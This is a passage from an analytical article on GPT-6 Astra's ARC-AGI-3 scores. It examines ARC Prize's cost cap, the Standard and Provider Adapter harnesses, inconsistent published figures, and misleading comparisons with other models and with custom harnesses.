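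The limit is one of the policy's criteria for choosing which models to test, and ARC Prize says it can change these criteria at any time with input from its board and academic panel. ARC Prize may have decided that OpenAI's new flagship justified the expense. OpenAI may also have supplied free credits, so that ARC Prize paid less than the retail prices in the table. But the policy has no exemption for free credits, and a limit that ignored them would do little to restrain a company with plenty of computing power.

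One purpose of the cap was to restrain such companies. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop, describes it as a way to stop labs from "drowning the benchmark in compute". ARC Prize had used the cap this way in December 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o3 on the first version of the benchmark. Chollet's statement, reproduced in Willison (2024), gave o3's score as 75.7% within the $10,000 cap and separately reported 87.5% for a setup with 172 times as much computing power. With Astra, ARC Prize separated the results by harness, and the cap had no visible effect.

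Astra's most expensive adapter run had the lowest score of the adapter runs, and its most expensive Standard run came fifth of six. Part of the overrun comes from OpenAI's prices. TNW put Astra's price per token at two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. At Sol's prices, the same tokens would have cost about $6,900 to $9,400 with the adapter, within the limit at every effort level. The Standard runs would still have exceeded the limit, at $10,400 to $19,900.

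Enforcing the limit would have changed the results considerably. If ARC Prize had stopped both headline runs at $10,000 and marked the remaining games as incorrect, Astra would have scored roughly 24% under the Standard harness and 53% with the adapter, assuming every game cost about the same and went about equally well. Those scores would have reflected OpenAI's prices more than Astra's ability to learn a game, so ARC Prize had a good reason to let the runs finish. It should have stated that reason and corrected the policy. As things stand, another company can't tell whether ARC Prize would stop its model at $10,000.

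ARC Prize also compared Astra's costs with those of people. Even the cheapest run cost about $315 a game, around 25 times what ARC Prize paid a tester per attempted game. ARC Prize made a second estimate that counted only the energy a person's brain uses, priced as electricity, which came to 0.067 cents a game. That figure is a poor match for Astra's costs because OpenAI's retail prices also have to cover hardware, staff and profit.

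### Other versions of the figures

Chollet's figure of 66% for the Standard harness is 3.3 points higher than the best of the six Standard results, a difference of nearly two games' worth. He may have been quoting a provisional result or misremembered. TNW treats the published table as the primary record, which is sensible because it gives the effort and cost behind each score.

ARC Prize gave 63% and 99% in its summary on X, which Marcus reproduces. The 63% is 62.7% rounded, but 99.9% would round to 100%. ARC Prize may have cut off the decimal to avoid announcing a perfect score. Or it may have been quoting the max-effort runs, whose scores of 62.7% and 98.6% round to 63% and 99%. The summary's third number, the 96% of levels on which Astra beat the human baseline, does come from those runs.

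If OpenAI took both the 98.6% in its embargoed draft and the final 99.9% from ARC Prize's table, it switched from the max-effort result to the high-effort one. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. That is true, but a reader who sees the score change can't tell whether the model improved, the test changed or the company picked another run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, suggested to Forlini that companies report what changed whenever they revise a score, which in this case would have taken only a few words about the effort setting.

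Forlini also reported that OpenAI's live post gave 99.99%. A copy of the post from 5 September has 99.9% in both the opening paragraph and the results table. Either OpenAI briefly showed a different figure or Forlini's article has an extra 9. No result in ARC Prize's table would round to 99.99%.

ARC Prize's index of results lists 99.95% for the whole GPT-6 family (Astra, Sol and Luna). This is probably the score from Astra's high-effort adapter run, given to one more decimal place. A score of 99.947%, for example, rounds to 99.95% at two decimal places and 99.9% at one. The 0.05-point gap from 100% is less than 3% of the credit for a single game, so the second decimal isn't useful for comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2, which the index lists at 100.00%.

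## Why ARC Prize puts 62.7% first

ARC Prize's announcement puts 62.7% before 99.9% wherever it gives Astra's two headline scores together, but it doesn't explain the order. Under the heading "Two Harnesses, Two Questions", ARC Prize explains what it thinks each harness measures, and its reasons for valuing the Standard harness would also be good reasons to put that harness's score first. This connection is an inference, and ARC Prize may simply have listed the older kind of test before the newer one.

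### What ARC Prize wants from a common harness

ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies. When every model gets the same grids, controls and rules about memory, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models themselves. With the Provider Adapter, the source of a difference is harder to judge. If Astra beat a Claude model there, the cause could be Astra itself or OpenAI's method of shortening long conversations.

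ARC Prize also wants the model to decide what to remember. The Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs to solve a game, but the model has to choose what to put in its visible notes. This choice is arguably part of understanding a game, because a player has to know how the game works to judge which details will matter later. With the adapter, the provider's features determine much of what the model remembers.

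ARC Prize also puts 62.7% first because it believes "a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under these conditions". On this view, success with the Standard harness is necessary for AGI but may not be sufficient. That would make 62.7% the more useful score for judging how far Astra is from AGI, since a score of 99.9% leaves almost no failures to study.

ARC Prize doesn't argue for this belief, which is open to challenge. The people who set the human baseline kept their private thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to replicate "the exact same testing procedure" for people and AI, and the Provider Adapter seems closer to that goal in how it handles memory. But a person who had to rely on recent screens and written notes could probably still win many of these games. It seems fair to expect the same of an AGI, if the term means a system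 that copes with awkward conditions as well as people do.

These reasons fit the purpose of the official leaderboard. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it wants to help the public get a sense of how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence. A leaderboard meant to help customers choose a product might need a different test.

### The case against custom harnesses

ARC Prize gathered some evidence for preferring a minimal setup before the launch in March 2026. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three Public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tried them on the full Public set, which the researchers hadn't been able to see. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but it scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness.

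ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards AGI, because success on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. Its own example only partly supports this. The game tr87 wasn't one of the three the researchers worked from, so the Duke harness apparently carried over to at least one unfamiliar game. And bp35 is unusually hard for people too (only two of 14 testers finished it), so Opus 4.6 may have failed there because it couldn't understand the game. The example does show that a custom harness can greatly improve a model's play in one game and make no difference in another, which is a good reason not to treat the improvement as general intelligence.

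ARC Prize's competition provides further evidence. Faisal describes a winning entry in the first milestone round whose best run had all the extra machinery in its code turned off. Its author also found that results on the Public games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard. The entry used GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model than Astra, so these findings may not apply to frontier models.

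None of this counts against the Provider Adapter. It contains no strategies for the games, and Astra scored 99.9% with it on hidden games whose mechanics mostly differ from those of the Public ones. If the adapter helped only on familiar games, Astra should have scored much lower. The March experiment is a reason to keep handmade harnesses off the official leaderboard, but only comparability and ARC Prize's belief about AGI can justify putting the Standard score above the adapter score.

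### How Astra compares under the same harness

ARC Prize's rule allows a direct comparison of the Standard scores:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% |

GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5. ARC Prize tried Opus 5 only at high effort, and at that setting GPT-6 Astra scored 1.8 times as high.

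A difference in prompts probably doesn't explain Astra's lead. When ARC Prize announced the result for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, it linked to a change in the default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. ARC Prize tested Sol, Opus 5 and Astra later, so all three should have received the updated prompt.

After Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000 on the Semi-Private set, ARC Prize wrote in the same thread that it would introduce "a hard max per game for costs". Splitting $10,000 equally among 55 games would allow about $182 per game, while Astra's best Standard run averaged about $475. If ARC Prize applied such a limit to Sol and Opus 5 and then lifted it for Astra, Astra had a better chance to finish long games. ARC Prize doesn't mention a per-game limit in the Astra announcement or the testing policy, so it's unclear whether one ever took effect.

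Even if it did, it probably explains little of Astra's lead over Sol. At Sol's lower token prices, Astra's best run would have cost about $190 a game on average, close to the supposed limit. Astra would still have lost some points on its most expensive games, but not enough to lower its score to 7.8%.

The two November scores come from ARC Prize's later tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the foundation's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives the 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The choice of harness can change which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points under the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads in ARC Prize's results index, with 100.00% to Fable's 97.72%. The index doesn't name a harness. Neither of its figures matches a Standard score, so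 both presumably come from the Provider Adapter.

This suggests a practical advantage of the Standard harness that ARC Prize didn't mention in September. Adapter scores have almost no room left to improve. GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 differ by 2.3 points in the index, little more than one game's worth, but their Standard scores differ by about five games' worth. Luck could account for some of the difference in Standard scores, since ARC Prize runs each setting only once. But GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score was 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and the adapter could not have shown that improvement because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with it.

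### Why 99.9% against 7.8% is misleading

The results table in OpenAI's launch post lists Astra's adapter score next to the Standard scores of Sol and Opus 5. The comparison therefore varies both the model and how much information it could retain.

Astra scored eight times as high as Sol under the Standard harness. The comparison that TNW says "ran widely" makes Astra look almost 13 times as good.

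One could also compare the two models with the adapter, but ARC Prize hasn't published that score for Sol. On launch day, Hacker News commenter intenex posted an estimate, attributed to OpenAI's scorecard, that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the same harness. The copy of the launch post that gives 99.9% doesn't include this estimate in its footnote about the harness. OpenAI took the post down and edited it after publication, so the estimate may have appeared only briefly.

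The estimate is plausible. On the Public set, OpenAI's two features raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Multiplying Sol's 7.8% by the same factor would give about 22%, and adding the same 25 points would give about 33%.

If 30% is about right, there are two ways to divide the 92-point difference between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%:

| Order of changes | Points from the new model | Points from the harness |
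|---|---|---|
| Replace Sol with Astra, then change the harness | 55 | 37 |
| Change the harness, then replace Sol with Astra | 70 | 22 |

The new model accounts for somewhere between 60% and 76% of the difference. No single percentage is correct, because the effect of the harness depends on the model. Better memory adds more points for Astra than for Sol, perhaps because Astra more often works out the right rules.

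A fair comparison can therefore make Astra's lead look larger or smaller than it does in the comparison ARC Prize prefers. With the adapter, Astra would lead Sol by more points than under the Standard harness, but the ratio between their scores would be smaller, at about three to one. A writer who uses 99.9% to compare Astra with another model also needs that model's adapter score.

Intenex called OpenAI's scorecard "extremely misleading" but accepted the 99.9% result as valid, arguing that the original harness was "unreasonably handicapped". OpenAI had made that complaint about the harness in more detail in July.

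### Does the Standard harness handicap OpenAI's models?

The Standard harness removes the private reasoning that OpenAI's models learn in training to rely on. OpenAI said that an earlier low public score had surprised it, and that it then found a generic harness was dropping the model's reasoning.

OpenAI also found it odd that Sol did so badly at simple 2D games when it had finished Pokémon FireRed. It pointed to a demonstration in which Sol, running in Codex, won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended. These examples don't isolate the effect of memory. Pokémon is a famous game with many published guides, Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, and Sol played both through other software. OpenAI's experiment with the Public games is much better evidence, because it ran the same model on the same games with different settings.

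By its own reasoning, ARC Prize could respond that a model can still write its conclusions in its visible reply, and that a system that learns as well as a person should be able to adapt to a limited memory. Astra's notes show that it can do this to some extent, and later models have scored higher under the same restriction. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 70.3% shows that the harness doesn't make these games impossible for models trained with retained reasoning.

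But adapting is harder when nobody explains the restriction. The launch prompt didn't warn models that they would lose their private reasoning, and the later invitation to take notes only hints at it. A model might reasonably expect its reasoning to remain available, as it does in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize could test how much the missing warning matters by adding one sentence about the lost reasoning to every model's prompt. That would keep the comparison equal and give no help with the games.

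Taking notes is also becoming a normal part of how people use Astra. In its launch post, OpenAI describes an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up. OpenAI says that repeatedly compressing the context into one summary can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. The feature preserves these details, and Astra can search the earlier conversation for anything its notes leave out. OpenAI planned to make this the default for Astra within weeks.

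This makes the Standard harness look less artificial, since a model that writes good notes will be more useful in Codex too. But in Codex, Astra can look through the earlier conversation for a fact it didn't write down, while under the Standard harness that fact can be lost for good.

A provider-neutral interface can also favour some ways of working over others. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as at low effort. If this happened because it did more of its thinking in visible text, the harness favours models that work that way.

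### Did Claude keep its private reasoning?

To compare Astra fairly with Opus 5, ARC Prize has to remove the same information from both models. The Decoder reported in July that there was a dispute over whether it had done so when comparing Sol with Opus 5. ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Claude's API already offered. If so, Opus 5 might have kept its private reasoning while Sol lost it, and part of Opus 5's lead would have come from better memory.

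The Decoder interpreted Chollet's response as an admission that ARC Prize's test had put Sol at a disadvantage. The statements it quotes are more cautious, and Chollet does not say in any of them that Claude had kept its reasoning.

ARC Prize's developer guide to the harness doesn't cover what happens to Claude's private reasoning. The September announcement suggests that Claude should have lost that reasoning, because ARC Prize describes the interface as the same for everyone and says models carry forward the notes they choose to keep. But Opus 5 was tested about six weeks earlier, and ARC Prize may have changed the software in between.

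The question remains open. The code is public, so a programmer could check whether the July version sent back only Claude's visible text or everything Anthropic's API had returned, but ARC Prize would still have to confirm that it used that version.

Whether Opus 5 kept its reasoning would affect how impressive Astra's lead looks. If it did, Astra scored twice as high with less memory, and the published scores understate Astra's advantage. The comparison with Sol is safer because OpenAI says Sol lost its reasoning, and ARC Prize's description implies that Astra did too. ARC Prize uses this harness to compare companies, but its most reliable comparison here is between two OpenAI models.

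### Training can differ even when the harness doesn't

A common harness can't show how much each company prepared its model for this kind of game. A commenter in the same Hacker News thread quotes Chollet as writing in February that scores would "go up fast" if big labs started targeting the benchmark directly.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an outside check on Opus 5 using Guanghan Ning's private Witness benchmark. Opus 5 scored 43.4, roughly level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

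Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the same genre, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Both could be right, since practice on puzzle games might improve a model's general reasoning while helping it most with familiar puzzles.

The same doubt applies to Astra, since OpenAI's launch post doesn't describe the model's training data. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, the 62.7% would fairly measure how well it plays ARC-AGI-3 but would be less reliable as a measure of how well it learns something truly new. Changing the harness wouldn't solve this.

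### What do customers buy?

OpenAI also argues that evaluators should test its models with the settings its customers use. This is persuasive for anyone choosing a model for long tasks, because they have little reason to care about performance in a setup that OpenAI advises against.

TNW instead credited the 99.9% to "an assembled system" and objected that OpenAI sells only a model. But it also acknowledged that any developer can use the adapter's features through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI is selling those features along with the model. TNW's distinction is also misleading because Astra needed a harness to score 62.7% too.

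ARC Prize can reply that its benchmark isn't a product review. Matching real use exactly would also be difficult, because Codex lets Astra run code, and customers who build their own software can add databases, search tools or other models. A test with all of these would measure a complete product well but make it harder to tell what the model contributed. The Provider Adapter is a compromise that includes the provider's memory features but no code tools.

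The 99.9% score is more relevant to customers who use OpenAI's recommended settings, while 62.7% may be more useful to those who plan to switch between several companies' models through one simple interface. Both would still need to test Astra on their own work.

### Near-perfect scores for Opus 5

Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official leaderboard, but several developers have built harnesses in which it finishes nearly every game. NVIDIA reports 100% with AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), a coding agent it first used to speed up programs for its graphics chips. AVO keeps a persistent memory, and a supervisor watches for repeated failures and can redirect the main agent. NVIDIA also reports that VISTA, the visual harness from MIT, completed every level with Opus 5.

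Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes another approach. Strands is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its harness saves the current board and a history of the game in text files. Opus 5 searches these files, runs its own scripts and then writes a list of moves. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, about 29 per game.

| Harness | Result with Opus 5 | Actions | Games |
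|---|---|---|---|
| AVO | 100% | 6,624 | Public set |
| Tycho | 100% | 6,641 | Public set |
| VISTA | All 183 levels | 7,542 | Public set |
| Strands Agents | 99.95% | Not given | 25 games |

Strands doesn't say in its post which set it used, but the number of games matches the Public set. None of these results comes from the Semi-Private games that ARC Prize used for Opus 5's 30.2%.

It is therefore wrong to say that any of these harnesses raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The MIT researchers calculated that Opus 5 scored about 40.7% on the Public set under ARC Prize's official harness. That is a better baseline than 30%, but comparing against it still doesn't isolate the effect of a harness, because NVIDIA used a different reasoning setting from ARC Prize and the developers of all these systems could study the games in advance.

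In the subtitle of its post, NVIDIA says AVO "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but further down it warns that the two numbers don't directly measure AVO's contribution and that its own result comes only from the Public set. TNW repeated the 30.2% comparison in the same article where it corrected the one between Astra and Sol. Strands also compares its result with 30.16% and concludes that a lot of "intelligence gets left on the table without a harness".

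Strands calls its harness "minimal" and says developers use the same one in production. The basic agent software fits that description, but the published code also includes tools taken from PRO-LONG and instructions for submitting ARC-AGI-3 moves. NVIDIA likewise used its general agent with an interface that drew on VISTA's design. These systems are more tailored to the benchmark than the Provider Adapter is, even if they don't include solutions to particular games.

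The results still show that Opus 5 can solve all the Public games with enough help, so its official score isn't the limit of what it can do. But they are much less useful for comparing models. In Tycho, Opus 5 and Sol both scored 100%, even though their official Public scores were 40.7% and 13.3%. westurner, another online commenter, quotes similar figures for a harness called Schema: 95.35% for Sol and 99% using Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When a harness brings such different models to nearly the same score, it hides the differences ARC Prize wants to measure.

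### Where ARC Prize puts the higher score first

ARC Prize doesn't always lead with the Standard score. In OpenAI's launch post, Kamradt says Astra surpassed the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The quotation leaves out that the 96% comes from the Provider Adapter, as do ARC Prize's own summaries.

This seems inconsistent with the reasons for preferring the Standard harness. If ARC Prize thinks an AGI should succeed with only visible notes, its main comparison between Astra and people should include that condition too. It could publish the share of levels on which Astra beat the human baseline under the Standard harness and the share Astra failed to finish.

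ARC Prize's results index has the same problem as OpenAI's table. A reader could easily conclude from its single, unlabelled ARC-AGI-3 column that OpenAI's models improved from 7.78% to 99.95% in two months under the same conditions. The index also gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 72.44%, but without a label, readers can't tell whether to compare it with Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%.

ARC Prize explains the two harnesses on its leaderboard page, but the index needs two ARC-AGI-3 columns, one for each harness, with a blank wherever ARC Prize hasn't run the test.
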